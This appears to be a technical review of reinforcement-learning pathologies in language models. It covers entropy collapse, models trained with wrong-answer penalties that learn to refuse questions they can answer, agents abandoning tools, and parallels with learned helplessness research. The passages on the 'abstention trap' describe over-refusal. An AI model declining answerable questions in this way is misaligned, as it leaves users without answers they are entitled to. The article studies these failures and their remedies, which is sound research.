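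Shorter reasoning wasn't always harmful. On the puzzle, average reasoning length fell from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 steps, but models trained without written reasoning did about as well, solving 20.7% of puzzles compared with 21.5%. The written reasoning may have helped little even before it got shorter.

Entropy can also stay high while the model's reasoning ignores the problem, which Wang and colleagues call *template collapse* in *RAGEN-2*. They argue that when rewards hardly vary, the entropy bonus and the KL anchor dominate the update and gradually remove the differences in reasoning between problems. This is plausible for the entropy bonus, which favours variety of any kind, but less clear for the anchor, which pulls the model towards a starting policy that did respond to the problem. Training on the prompts with the most varied rewards improved both performance and the link between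 problem and reasoning. This supports the claim that low reward variation contributes to the collapse, but does not show which of the two terms causes it.

### Which variety has the model lost?

In November, Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, argued that a single entropy figure can't distinguish a model that has stopped making mistakes from one that has forgotten good strategies. Average entropy per word combines successful and failed answers:

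$$H = p_+ H_+ + p_- H_-$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the shares of successes and failures. Suppose successful answers have an entropy of 0.3 and failed ones 0.6. If the success rate rises from 30% to 70%, the average falls from 0.51 to 0.39, although neither kind of answer has become less varied.

Yu, Li and Wu trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six methods. Failed answers had higher entropy than successful ones in all 12 comparisons. The covariance formula predicted the direction of entropy changes between checkpoints in 42 of 44 cases, so the dispute is about what falling entropy means rather than how it happens.

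One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training. Its 3-billion-parameter model solved 61.0% of a set of maths problems, up from 48.6% before training. But the share it could solve within 64 attempts fell from 92.8% to 85.6%, and it kept only 83.7% of its original variety of correct strategies, the lowest figure for that model size. The fall in entropy removed useful alternatives along with errors. These results come from one model family and one random seed.

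*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy fell faster on prompts like those in training than on others. A model's responses can therefore lose their variety on the task it needs to relearn while still looking varied on average.

An entropy method can do little after a breakdown, as one of Yu, Li and Wu's runs shows. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% accuracy at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and stayed near zero. Its answers ran to the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. In most updates around that time, the rewards were all the same and Clip-Cov had no words to act on.

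### When collapse becomes passivity

Entropy alone doesn't determine whether an agent is passive, because it measures how concentrated a policy is and not which behaviour it favours. A robot that drives 99.9% of the time has the same entropy, 0.008, as one that waits 99.9% of the time. A language model that picks evenly among 100 wordings of the same refusal has an entropy of 4.6 over those answers, but it never attempts the task.

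Entropy collapse makes an agent passive when waiting or refusing has the higher advantage while the policy is narrowing. A penalty for moving can create that advantage before the agent has found the goal, and so can a length penalty when every answer fails. The agent then rarely tries the useful action, so it stays passive even if the designer later removes the penalty. If a useless movement had the higher advantage instead, the agent would keep repeating that movement and be equally unable to recover.

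Passivity can also come before the fall in entropy. If an agent already waits most of the time and loses a little whenever it acts, each failure makes an unlikely action even less likely, which lowers the agent's entropy further.

Recovery depends less on total entropy than on how often the agent still tries the useful behaviour. With 256 attempts per training step, a behaviour with a probability of 0.001 occurs about once every four steps. If the probability falls to one in a million, it occurs about once every 3,900 steps, which is longer than many training runs.

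## Why do penalties teach models to abstain or to abandon their tools?

A language model that doesn't know an answer can guess or decline. If the reward counts only right answers, a guess can't lower the score, so training encourages confident false answers, which researchers call *hallucinations*. A growing number of them therefore train models with a reward of +1 for a right answer, $-\lambda$ for a wrong one and 0 for *abstention*, such as replying "I don't know". An answer that is right with probability $q$ then earns $q - \lambda(1-q)$ on average, which is above zero only if

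$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

This is the break-even rule for acting, except that the alternative is declining instead of waiting. Researchers call it Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. The threshold is 0.5 at $\lambda = 1$ and about 0.82 at $\lambda = 4.5$. At $\lambda = 4.5$, a model should answer a question it gets right 90% of the time and decline one it gets right 70% of the time.

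Training adjusts one set of weights in response to sampled answers, rather than applying this threshold to each question separately. It can produce a model that declines questions it would almost always get right.

### Why abstention gets an early start

Suppose a group of eight answers to a hard question contains six wrong answers and two abstentions. With $\lambda = 1$, the mean reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each abstention has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. A larger $\lambda$ gives the same advantages because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to $\lambda$. If one of the six wrong answers were right instead, its advantage would be +2.12, but each abstention would still get +0.71. Abstentions have a positive advantage whenever the group's mean reward is below zero.

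In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions. Most of the groups that mixed abstentions with other answers contained no right answer. In training runs with $\lambda = 1$, accuracy dropped during the first steps at all three batch sizes. With the smallest batch size, 64, the model soon abstained every time, so all its rewards were 0 and learning stalled. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap".

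The trap didn't appear when wrong answers and abstentions both earned 0, because groups with no right answer then produced no update. Abstention disappeared, and accuracy rose.

A model should learn to abstain on questions it can't answer, but penalties do harm when they also teach it to abstain on questions it can answer.

### How hard questions silence easy ones

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that this spread can end in a model that refuses everything. They represent the decision by a score $v$, which sets the probability of answering at $p = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. Compared with abstaining, answering gains $m = (1+\lambda)q - \lambda$ on average. If each question had its own score, training would change that score at the rate

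$$\frac{dv}{dt} = p(1-p)\,\big[\,m - \beta(v - v_0)\,\big]$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL anchor and $v_0$ is the starting model's score.

The factor $p(1-p)$ multiplies both the push from the reward and the pull from the anchor, so the two fade together and the anchor does not take over once the reward's push has faded. The same factor slows the revival of any rare action. An entropy bonus has the same weakness. A KL penalty in the opposite direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, avoids it because the penalty grows without limit as the model stops answering. Che and colleagues calculate that this penalty would hold the answer rate at a level roughly proportional to $\beta$.

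The shared factor makes it hard to return from abstention, but it doesn't cause the abstention. With a separate score for each question and a weak anchor, training ends close to Chow's rule. In the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse, collapse needs three conditions at once:

- Answering every question loses reward on average.
- All questions share the parameters that turn the model's confidence into a decision, and the confidence signal has a limited range.
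- Abstaining is an action that the model samples during training.

Suppose the model gets half of the questions right 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. With $\lambda = 4.5$, answering gains 0.45 on an easy question and loses 3.4 on a hard one. The best policy is to answer only the easy half. But a score shared by all the questions responds to the average, a loss of 1.475, so it falls for both kinds. The model can also learn to separate them, but much more slowly. With $\lambda = 1$, the easy half gains 0.8 and the hard half loses 0.6, so answering everything gains 0.1 on average and the collapse doesn't start.

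The fall follows a simple law. Let $D$ be the average loss from answering. Once $p$ is small, the shared score falls at a rate of about $Dp$, and $p$ shrinks in proportion, so

$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx -Dp^2, \qquad p(t) \approx \frac{1}{1/p_0 + Dt}$$

The average reward is $-Dp$, which rises towards zero like $-1/t$. If the model in the example answers 88% of questions at the start, its average reward rises from about −1.3 to −0.01 over 100 units of training time, while the share of questions it answers falls to 0.7%. A developer who watched only the reward curve would see steady improvement.

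This calculation leaves out the anchor and the slow separation of easy from hard questions. Che and colleagues' full proof includes both and gives the same law, up to logarithmic factors. Eventually the separation is large enough for answering to be worthwhile again, and the model starts to recover. However, the separation grows only with the logarithm of training time, so the wait grows exponentially with the separation required.

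### A model that stopped answering what it knew

Che and colleagues tested the prediction on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model was right 15–35% of the time on 80% of the training questions, and at least 90% of the time on the other 20%. With $\lambda = 4.5$, answering every question therefore lost reward on average. The model had to begin its response with one of two words, meaning "answer" or "refuse", so the researchers could read off the exact probability of answering.

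They then looked at 500 easy questions that were not in the training data. The median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. This counts as mistaken inaction under the test of making the agent act, because answering at 95% accuracy would have earned 0.725 per question, compared with 0 for refusing.

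In a control run that removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, the median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000. The penalties on hard questions had therefore caused the collapsed models to stop answering easy ones. In those models, the reward gradient on a test batch was exactly zero and the anchor's gradient was below $2 \times 10^{-10}$. In the control, the reward gradient was 108.

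A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, although it started out more cautious, answering only about half of the questions it could get right. Its probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps, then recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The median probability on the easy questions ended at 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so the model still declined many of them.

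These experiments show that the collapse can happen in a full language model, which the proofs don't completely cover, but the experiments don't show how common it is. Che and colleagues built the question mix to meet their first condition, used one family of models, and gave the model an explicit switch for refusing. A model that refuses in its own words might behave differently.

### A penalty that GRPO can't see

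The experiments with full language models used a method that subtracts a baseline but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With GRPO's division, the penalty can lose its effect on the threshold. Suppose abstention is already so common that a group of eight contains just one answer. If it is right, its advantage is +2.65. If it is wrong, its advantage is −2.65, whether $\lambda$ is 1 or 100. The average push towards answering is then proportional to

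$$q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$$

so the updates favour answering whenever $q$ is above 0.5. The designer who set $\lambda = 4.5$ wanted a threshold of 0.82. On a question with $q = 0.7$, an answer loses 0.65 on average, but GRPO still makes rare answers more likely.

This shift occurs only when answers are rare. When they are common, the average update makes them less likely on the same question, as the designer intended. The answer rate settles between these two regimes, on the order of $1/G$, where $G$ is the group size. How often the model answers such questions therefore depends on the group size and hardly at all on the penalty.

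The division can also halt a collapse. When half the questions are easy and half are hard, the average of $2q-1$ is +0.1, so the shared score would stop falling once answers became rare. With four hard questions for every easy one, the average is −0.32, and the score would keep falling.

Dynamic sampling, which discards groups of answers that all received the same reward and samples more, doesn't solve the problem. Che and colleagues prove that it leaves the reward's expected effect per sampled answer unchanged, so the model takes fewer, larger steps in the same direction.

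### Is the collapse irreversible?

Gao and colleagues describe the abstention trap as irreversible, which is too strong as a general principle but may well be true within an ordinary training budget. The description holds while every sampled answer is an abstention, because nothing in the reward then favours a return to answering. But Che and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model recovered. The three smaller models had not recovered by step 8,000, when two of them had a median below one in a million.

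Most runs don't reach total refusal. The table shows Gao and colleagues' results on NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries. The last column shows right answers minus wrong answers, which is the average reward at $\lambda = 1$ in percentage points.

| Model and reward | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no further training | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −21.5 |
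| Qwen2.5-7B, right answers only | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% | −26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, +1, 0 or −1 | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | +6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no further training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, right answers only | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | +12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, +1, 0 or −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | +23.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | +26.0 |

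The Qwen model with an abstention rate of 83.0% is the best of the four Qwen models by the reward it trained on, even though that rate looks like a collapse. Gao and colleagues' reliability score, which also rewards answering, rates it far below KARL. The KARL version gives 14.4 points more right answers and 19.1 points more wrong ones, so only about 43% of the extra answers are right, below the 50% threshold. For Llama the figure is 60%, so the three-valued reward did make that model too cautious. These comparisons are between separately trained models, and a firmer test would force each model to answer the questions it declined.

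The rows with +1, 0 or −1 use the reward from TruthRL, a method that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to Che and colleagues, TruthRL reduced hallucination without runaway refusal. They give three reasons why this doesn't contradict their theory. TruthRL sets $\lambda = 1$, which already puts the intended threshold at 0.5, so GRPO's division can't shift it. Its training questions may have been easy enough for answering to earn more reward than abstaining on average, especially if the model could consult retrieved documents. And average reward also rises when a model is collapsing.

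The second reason is the most important, because the first concerns only the threshold and the third is a warning about one kind of evidence. But it can't fully explain why some models still answer some questions after training. On NaturalQuestions, the untrained Qwen model got 34% of its answers right and the untrained Llama model 41%, so answering everything probably lost reward for both. Yet their trained versions in the table answered 17% and 46% of the questions. A collapse into abstaining is possible when answering a mix of questions loses reward on average, but other settings, such as batch size, help determine how far it goes.

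### Two ways to keep the model answering

KARL makes the reward for abstaining depend on the other answers in the group. If any of them is right, an abstention earns −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is right, it earns +1. In the group with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, each abstention's advantage falls from +0.71 to −0.38.

In the group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, KARL's reward still gives each abstention +1.73, so that reward alone wouldn't remove the early push toward abstaining. Gao and colleagues therefore train in two stages. In the first, they reward only right answers on half of the questions, so groups in that half with no right answers don't change the model. In the second, they use KARL's reward on all questions, which teaches the model to abstain where it still fails.

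The mixture in the first stage matters. When Gao and colleagues used KARL's reward throughout, the Llama model got 36.0% of the questions right instead of 42.7%. When they rewarded only right answers in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining, and it never started again in the second stage because it no longer produced any abstentions to reward. A model can get stuck refusing for the same reason, when it produces too few answers to reward.

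KARL also changes when the model should abstain. If the model gets a question right 10% of the time, 57% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one right answer, and KARL penalizes abstaining in those groups, whereas under the original rule with $\lambda = 1$ the model should abstain on that question. Some of KARL's extra answers therefore come from changing the objective rather than from pursuing the original one more effectively.

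Che and colleagues keep the threshold but remove abstention from training. The model must answer every question and report a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. With $Y = 1$ for a right answer and $Y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$wY + 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

The last part is the *Brier score*, which is highest on average when the reported confidence $c$ equals the true chance $q$ of being right. The slope of this average with respect to $c$ is $2(q-c)$, so training pushes $c$ toward $q$ whenever they differ, no matter how rarely the model would choose to answer. After training, the developer sets the threshold, for example by showing only answers with a confidence above 0.82.

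The weight $w$ has to be larger than 1. Without the first term, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence scores 0.79 on average, while a model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence scores 1, so training would reward the first model for getting worse. The problem also returns if the score is flat below the threshold. In a simulation where all reported confidences below 0.75 earned the same score, the model's confidence got stuck at 0.7499.

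In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions above the confidence threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The single 7-billion-parameter run ended with 98% of questions above the threshold and 94% accuracy. A small readout attached to the model's internal state supplied the confidence, so we don't know whether confidence stated in words would work as well. The confidence that language models state tends to reflect how committed they are to an answer more than how likely it is to be right.

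### Tools that fall out of use

Calling a tool, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, is also optional, and it can become rare even when the designer doesn't penalize it. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, trained a visual agent to answer questions about the positions of objects in photographs. The agent could zoom in on part of an image before answering. It did so in about 20% of its attempts at first, and in about 2% after 80 training steps. Meanwhile, its accuracy on the main benchmark, 3DSRBench, rose from 54.5% to 59.2%.

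Kim and colleagues compared this run with several others that started from the same agent. The agent scored 77.6% at the start on a second benchmark, CV-Bench-3D.

| Training | Tool use at the start and end | 3DSRBench | CV-Bench-3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | 20%, 2% | 59.2% | 76.7% |
| Same, tool banned | 0%, 0% | 58.1% | – |
| Bonus for right answers that used the tool | 20%, 100% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
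| Entropy bonus | 20%, 3% | 62.9% | 78.8% |
| Entropy bonus, tool banned | 0%, 0% | 57.8% | – |

Making the agent use the tool every time raised accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the agent lost little on this task by giving the tool up. The best agent also ended up rarely using it. Kim and colleagues interpret the tool as scaffolding, because zooming in early in training exposes the agent to more of each image and what it learns remains useful after it stops zooming. The entropy bonus supports this interpretation, because it helped only when the tool was available. The gap between 59.2% and 58.1% is weaker support, since it is small enough that it could easily come from chance differences between runs.

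One paper suggests that tool use declines because an attempt with a tool takes more steps and is harder to learn from. Tool use fell even though the setup had already removed two hidden penalties on long attempts. It excluded attempts that ran out of turns instead of counting them as failures, and it averaged the loss over all tokens rather than within each answer. Tool use can fall without any penalty if direct answers to the same question succeed slightly more often, because GRPO then favours them.

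### When the blame lands on the tool call

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) gives a more detailed explanation, based on how GRPO distributes credit within an attempt. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a tool call that worked gets a negative advantage if the agent later makes a reasoning mistake.

Suppose three attempts at a problem are right and one is wrong, which gives advantages of +0.58 and −1.73. All have four turns, but each right attempt spends 100 tokens on tool calls and the wrong one spends 200. The total credit on tool-call tokens is

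$$3 \times 100 \times 0.577 \;-\; 200 \times 1.732 \approx -173$$

The total is negative even though most attempts succeeded. In general, it is negative exactly when wrong attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than right ones, which is often the case because a model tends to retry after a call fails. Averaging the loss over tokens gives long attempts more weight, and this turned a positive total into a negative one in 73.6% of the batches examined.

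But a negative total doesn't necessarily make tool calls rarer. The choice between calling a tool and answering directly depends on how their advantages compare at the same point, and direct answers that fail have negative advantages too. In the main experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model kept using tools at about the same rate, but the share of its calls that ran successfully declined. Its accuracy also declined, falling below that of a model trained without tools. A smaller model trained with the ReTool method did increasingly answer without tools, even as its training accuracy rose.

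The proposed remedy raises the average advantage of tool-call tokens to zero when it is negative, compares the rewards of attempts with and without tools on the same problem, and keeps training on earlier calls from successful attempts. Together, these changes raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 28.6% to 33.2%. Removing any one of them lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 3.0 points. This is good evidence that misplaced credit harms tool use, but misplaced credit explains badly formed calls better than it explains abandoned tools.

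### When the format breaks

*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that seems to have given up its tools but has a different problem. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on tasks that require several tool calls in a row and rewarded it only for completing the whole task. Its score fell from 3.5% before training to 0% after.

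Early in training, the model produced both proper tool calls and ordinary replies. Then the markers for the start of a tool call and the end of a turn began to appear in the wrong places. By the end, nearly all of its output was a start-of-call marker followed immediately by an end-of-turn marker. This was degenerate output, not a learned strategy of working without tools.

On a different set of tool tasks, the model's average score fell from 31.6% before training to 0% afterward when the prompts used the usual format. With another format for tool calls, it fell only from 26.0% to 24.75%. The model had kept most of its ability but no longer showed it in the usual format. This evidence covers only simple tasks, because the model scored 0% on multi-turn tasks in the second format even before training.

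Hao and colleagues prevented the collapse by alternating reinforcement learning with supervised training on correct solutions to tasks the model had failed. The best version of this method, which also trained the model on written reflections about its attempts, raised its score on the original tasks to 25.75%. But that model scored only 12.0% in the unfamiliar format, so the method tied its skill more closely to the training format.

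### Efficiency or lost ability?

Some agents should use their tools less. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, show a trained model that runs a program to do elementary arithmetic. They argue that a uniform penalty on tool calls is the wrong cure, because it also discourages calls on problems that need them. Their alternative multiplies the reward for each attempt by

$$d + (1-d)\,e^{-b(c - c_{\min})}$$

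where $d$ is the share of failed attempts in the group, $c$ is the number of tool calls in this attempt, $c_{\min}$ is the smallest number in any successful attempt, and $b$ sets the strength of the penalty. They exempt attempts without any tool calls. With $b = 0.5$, a right answer that made two unnecessary calls keeps 43% of its reward if 90% of the group succeeded, but 94% if only 10% did.

If every attempt fails, $d$ is 1 and the penalty disappears, so the method avoids the drift that small length penalties cause in groups of failures. It also requires at least two of the 16 attempts at each problem to use no tools, so that training can reveal whether the tool was necessary.

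On four sets of questions that require looking up facts, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way made 2.0 tool calls per question, compared with 2.5 under GRPO. Its average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, rose from 36.3 to 42.9. The method also gives some tokens more weight than others, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the result shows that an agent can perform better while calling its tools less often.

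A drop in tool use doesn't by itself show whether an agent has become more efficient or lost the ability to use the tool. To find out, the experimenter has to run the same questions twice, once with the tool forbidden and once with its use forced. If accuracy is the same, the agent is saving effort. If forced use gives better answers, the agent underrates the tool and is wrong to avoid it. If the forced calls fail to run, the agent has lost either the skill itself or only the ability to use it in that format, and a test in a second format can show which.

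Kim and colleagues' agents allow roughly this comparison. On 3DSRBench, always using the tool helped so little that the decline in tool use looks mostly like efficiency. On CV-Bench-3D, the agent that gave up the tool lost 0.9 points, but the agent that always used it lost 3.1, so the lack of zooming probably didn't cause the first agent's drop.

Avoiding a tool can be efficient on one set of tasks but a mistake on another. If a model calls the tool in 2% of attempts, about 15% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one call, so training on a task that needs the tool could bring its use back fairly quickly.

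## How far does the comparison with learned helplessness hold?

In psychology, *learned helplessness* refers to the finding that animals given shocks they couldn't stop may later fail to escape shocks they could stop. Several AI papers now apply the term to models that refuse and agents that get stuck. Whether the term fits depends on whether the subject has *control*, meaning that outcomes depend on its own actions. Control is different from success, since an agent can have control and still fail nearly every time, or receive plenty of rewards without having control.

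### Three groups of dogs

In 1967, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave pairs of dogs a series of electric shocks. One dog in each pair could end a shock by pressing a panel with its head. The other dog was *yoked* to the first, meaning that its panel did nothing and its shocks ended when its partner pressed. Both dogs therefore received the same shocks, but only one controlled them. A third group received no shocks.

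Later, each dog went into a box where it could end a shock by jumping over a low barrier. The dogs that had controlled their earlier shocks learned to escape as well as the unshocked dogs did, but most of the yoked dogs never learned. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) also describes a follow-up in which dogs first controlled their shocks and then received inescapable ones. These dogs still learned to escape, an effect the researchers called *immunization*.

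The original explanation was that an animal compares how likely relief is when it acts and when it doesn't:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{relief} \mid \text{act}) - P(\text{relief} \mid \text{no act})$$

For a yoked dog, $\Delta P$ is zero for every act. On this account, the dog learns that nothing it does matters and expects the same in the next situation. It therefore tries less, and when it happens to jump, the earlier learning makes it harder to connect the jump with the relief.

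A reward-trained agent would not become passive for this reason alone. If a reward arrives with probability $q$ whatever the agent does, every action has the same expected reward, so on average nothing favours waiting. But if acting carries a penalty $c$, the expected reward is $q - c$ for acting and $q$ for waiting, so without control even a small penalty makes waiting the better choice.

### Why the researchers reversed their theory

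The original theory couldn't easily explain why the yoked animals' passivity wore off after two or three days, since a learned belief should last longer. It also didn't explain why inescapable shock changed so much else, including sleep, appetite and aggression.

In 2016, Maier and Seligman reversed their original explanation, concluding that passivity is the default response to prolonged shock and that animals instead learn that they have control. In their revised account, the shock itself produces passivity by strongly activating brainstem cells that release serotonin. When an animal can control the shock, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and inhibits those cells.

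Most of the evidence comes from rats that could stop shocks to their tails by turning a wheel. When researchers switched off the relevant part of the cortex, the rats learned to turn the wheel just as quickly, but they later behaved like yoked rats. When researchers activated the same area during inescapable shocks, the rats later escaped normally. Baratta and colleagues also report that control in adolescence still protected rats 56 days later, long after the effects of inescapable shock would have worn off.

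Control doesn't protect every animal from becoming passive. Female rats learned to turn the wheel as well as males did, but were as passive afterwards as their yoked partners. They seemed to learn the response as a habit, using a different brain circuit from the males. When researchers pushed them towards using the males' circuit, control protected them too.

The revision weakens the comparison with AI in one respect, because a neural network has no passive response that prolonged punishment triggers. Its default behavior is whatever its starting policy produces.

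### Lack of control, or rare reward?

A person who can't influence an outcome will also find that trying is rarely rewarded, and that rarity alone might be enough to make them stop trying. Teodorescu and Erev (2014), in *Learned Helplessness and Learned Prevalence*, ran an experiment to separate three possible reasons for not exploring: the environment is uncontrollable, the average reward for exploring is low, or rewards for exploring are rare. Rarity predicted people's behaviour better than either of the other two. A simple model in which people decide from a small sample of past experiences reproduced the results.

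When people judge an option from a small sample of past tries, rare wins can discourage them more than frequent wins with the same average gain. Suppose each try costs 1, and a person recalls five earlier tries at random and tries again only if those five made a profit overall. A 10% chance of winning 20 and a 50% chance of winning 4 both gain 1 per try on average. But 59% of samples from the first option contain no wins, so the person usually declines it, whereas they decline the second only 19% of the time. Unlike the hot stove effect, this error can persist however much experience a person has, because they consult only a little of it. GRPO has a similar bias when it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

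Hew and Bramley (2026), in *Causal inference and learned helplessness*, tested control and reward together. In their online game, 93 people moved sliders to keep a linked variable inside a target zone. They lost 1 point for each intervention and earned 5 for each time step the variable was in the zone. Throughout the game, the zone was wide for some participants and narrow for others. During training, some had reliable links between the variables, while others had weak, erratic links and more random noise. In the later test, everyone had reliable links.

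People who had trained with little control intervened about 4.6 fewer times in test rounds of 30 steps (p = 0.010). People with a narrow zone intervened about 0.7 fewer times, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.696). Those who had both little control and a narrow zone scored no better than if they had never touched a slider.

This supports the importance of control, but it doesn't rule out rare rewards as the explanation, because participants with little control were also rewarded less often for acting. Hew and Bramley's counts from the training rounds imply that a reward followed 22% of interventions with high control and 8% with low control, compared with 18% with a wide zone and 12% with a narrow one. Lowering control, which reduced later activity, therefore also made rewards for acting rarer than narrowing the zone did. The estimated effect of zone size is also imprecise, and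 is compatible with a true difference of up to about four interventions.

Hew and Bramley also note that their low-control condition combined weak links with extra noise, so either could have caused the effect. They add that because the zone stayed the same size in the test, the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of earlier rare rewards.

### What an expectation of no control does to exploration

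Some psychologists have modelled helplessness as a belief that an agent brings to a new situation. Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan (2008), in *Psychiatry*, used slot machines with unknown payouts. Their agent predicts the next reward $r$ from machine $a$ by combining a flat guess $B(r)$, which treats all payouts as equally likely, with what it has seen:

$$P(r \mid a) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + N_a}\,B(r) + \frac{N_a(r)}{\alpha + N_a}$$

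Here $N_a$ is the number of times the agent has played the machine, and $N_a(r)$ is how often it paid $r$. A larger $\alpha$ means the agent expects less control. At $\alpha = 0$, it expects a new machine to repeat its first payout forever, while at a very large $\alpha$ it expects past payouts to be no help in predicting future ones.

Suppose payouts range from 1 to 5, and a familiar machine has paid 2 twice and 4 three times, an average of 3.2. A new machine has an expected payout of 3. With two plays left and $\alpha = 0$, playing the familiar machine twice is worth 6.40. Trying the new one first is worth 6.72, because the agent can stay with it if it pays 4 or 5 and otherwise go back. With $\alpha = 5$, trying the new machine first is worth 6.16 and starting with the familiar one is worth 6.21, so the agent no longer explores.

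This resembles the value of information that kept the far-sighted agent trying after nine failures. An agent that expects little control values information less, so it may stop exploring before it has failed at all. It then becomes passive only if the familiar option is to wait.

Huys and colleagues acknowledge that unpredictability is an imperfect measure of control. If every action always led to the same bad outcome, an agent could predict the outcome perfectly but have no control over it. In their experiment, 17 healthy people and 15 people with depression chose between slot machines that were first erratic and then reliable. Participants who scored higher on a hopelessness questionnaire behaved as if they expected less control, especially once the machines became reliable. The sample was small, and the depressed participants were older, although the analysis adjusted for age.

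Helplessness also involves carrying an expectation from one situation to another. *Learned helplessness and generalization* (Lieder, Goodman and Huys, 2013) examines this transfer. *Controllability and Resource-Rational Planning*, by the same researchers, presents a related model in which an agent that perceives less control has less reason to spend mental effort on planning.

The reinforcement-learning methods discussed so far have no explicit belief about control that could carry over in this way. A network may still generalize from one task to another, but it would take an experiment to show that the network has learned something about control and not just a habit.

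### Fish that stop swimming, then start again

Zebrafish larvae have a mechanism that makes them inactive after failed attempts. In 2019, Mu and colleagues studied larvae in a virtual environment where moving stripes made them swim forwards. Normally, each swim shifted the stripes as if the fish had advanced. When the researchers removed this feedback, the fish eventually stopped swimming for tens of seconds.

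Certain neurons respond to the failed swims by releasing norepinephrine, a chemical that also raises arousal. Neighbouring support cells called *astroglia* accumulate a signal as the failures continue, and eventually cause other neurons to suppress swimming. In *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025) traced the later steps. The astroglia release ATP, which breaks down into adenosine. The adenosine then activates the neurons that suppress swimming.

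The fish swim harder before they stop. When Chen, Duque and colleagues blocked the receptors through which norepinephrine acts on the astroglia, the fish still struggled at first but were less passive afterwards. So the fish have separate pathways for trying harder and for giving up. GRPO has no counterpart to either pathway, because it doesn't change the policy when all attempts fail equally.

The pause is also temporary. A fish that resumes swimming after half a minute can discover that swimming works again, much like an agent that retries an abandoned option every 50 steps. The fish is therefore a poor model for an agent that never tries again, but it shows how a learner can save effort without making its mistake permanent.

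Similar behaviour can come from different mechanisms, even among animals. *Neuromodulation and Behavioral Flexibility in Larval Zebrafish* (2021), a review, reports that when young zebrafish received inescapable shocks, activity in the brain region that releases serotonin fell as they became passive. In rats, activity in the corresponding region rises. If researchers can't infer the mechanism from passivity in two vertebrates, they have even less reason to infer it from passivity in a neural network.

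### Two copies of one language model

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, November 2026) reports a version of the yoked experiment on Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. An advantage of using models instead of dogs is that both members of a pair can start as identical copies.

The copies played a game in which they answered A or B twice. The copy with control had a 90% chance of earning a reward of 1 if it answered B and then A, and a 10% chance otherwise. Its yoked twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies lost 0.2 for starting with B, which represented the effort of pressing the panel. All copies had learned to answer B and then A before the game began.

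Over eight pairs, the copies with control gave the rewarded answer in 4,039 of 4,096 episodes. Their twins must therefore have received a reward about 89% of the time, which gives the following average scores for each answer.

| Answer | Copy with control | Yoked copy |
|---|---|---|
| B, then A | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| A, then A | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| A, then B | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| B, then B | −0.10 | 0.69 |

The yoked copies learned to avoid the cost. They answered A twice in 2,369 episodes, compared with 23 for the copies with control. (Answering A and then B was equally cheap, but a copy that already tended to answer B and then A could avoid the cost by changing only its first answer.)

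Avoiding B looks like the yoked dogs' giving up on the panel, but it was the best policy available to the yoked copies, raising their score by 0.2 per episode. The lower score from B and the lack of control were enough to cause the avoidance. Failure wasn't the cause, since the copies were rewarded in almost nine episodes out of ten.

### Did the yoked copies learn more slowly afterwards?

The dogs' passivity mattered because it persisted when escape became possible. Schulz therefore gave every copy a new task with different answer words, keeping only the weights from the first game. Schulz then measured how much each copy's average score over 32 updates exceeded its starting score. Reference copies had received no reward training during the first game.

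The table shows differences in this gain, in percentage points. The last row comes from a second experiment with a different task and measure, so the size of that difference isn't comparable with the others.

| Comparison | Difference in gain | 95% interval |
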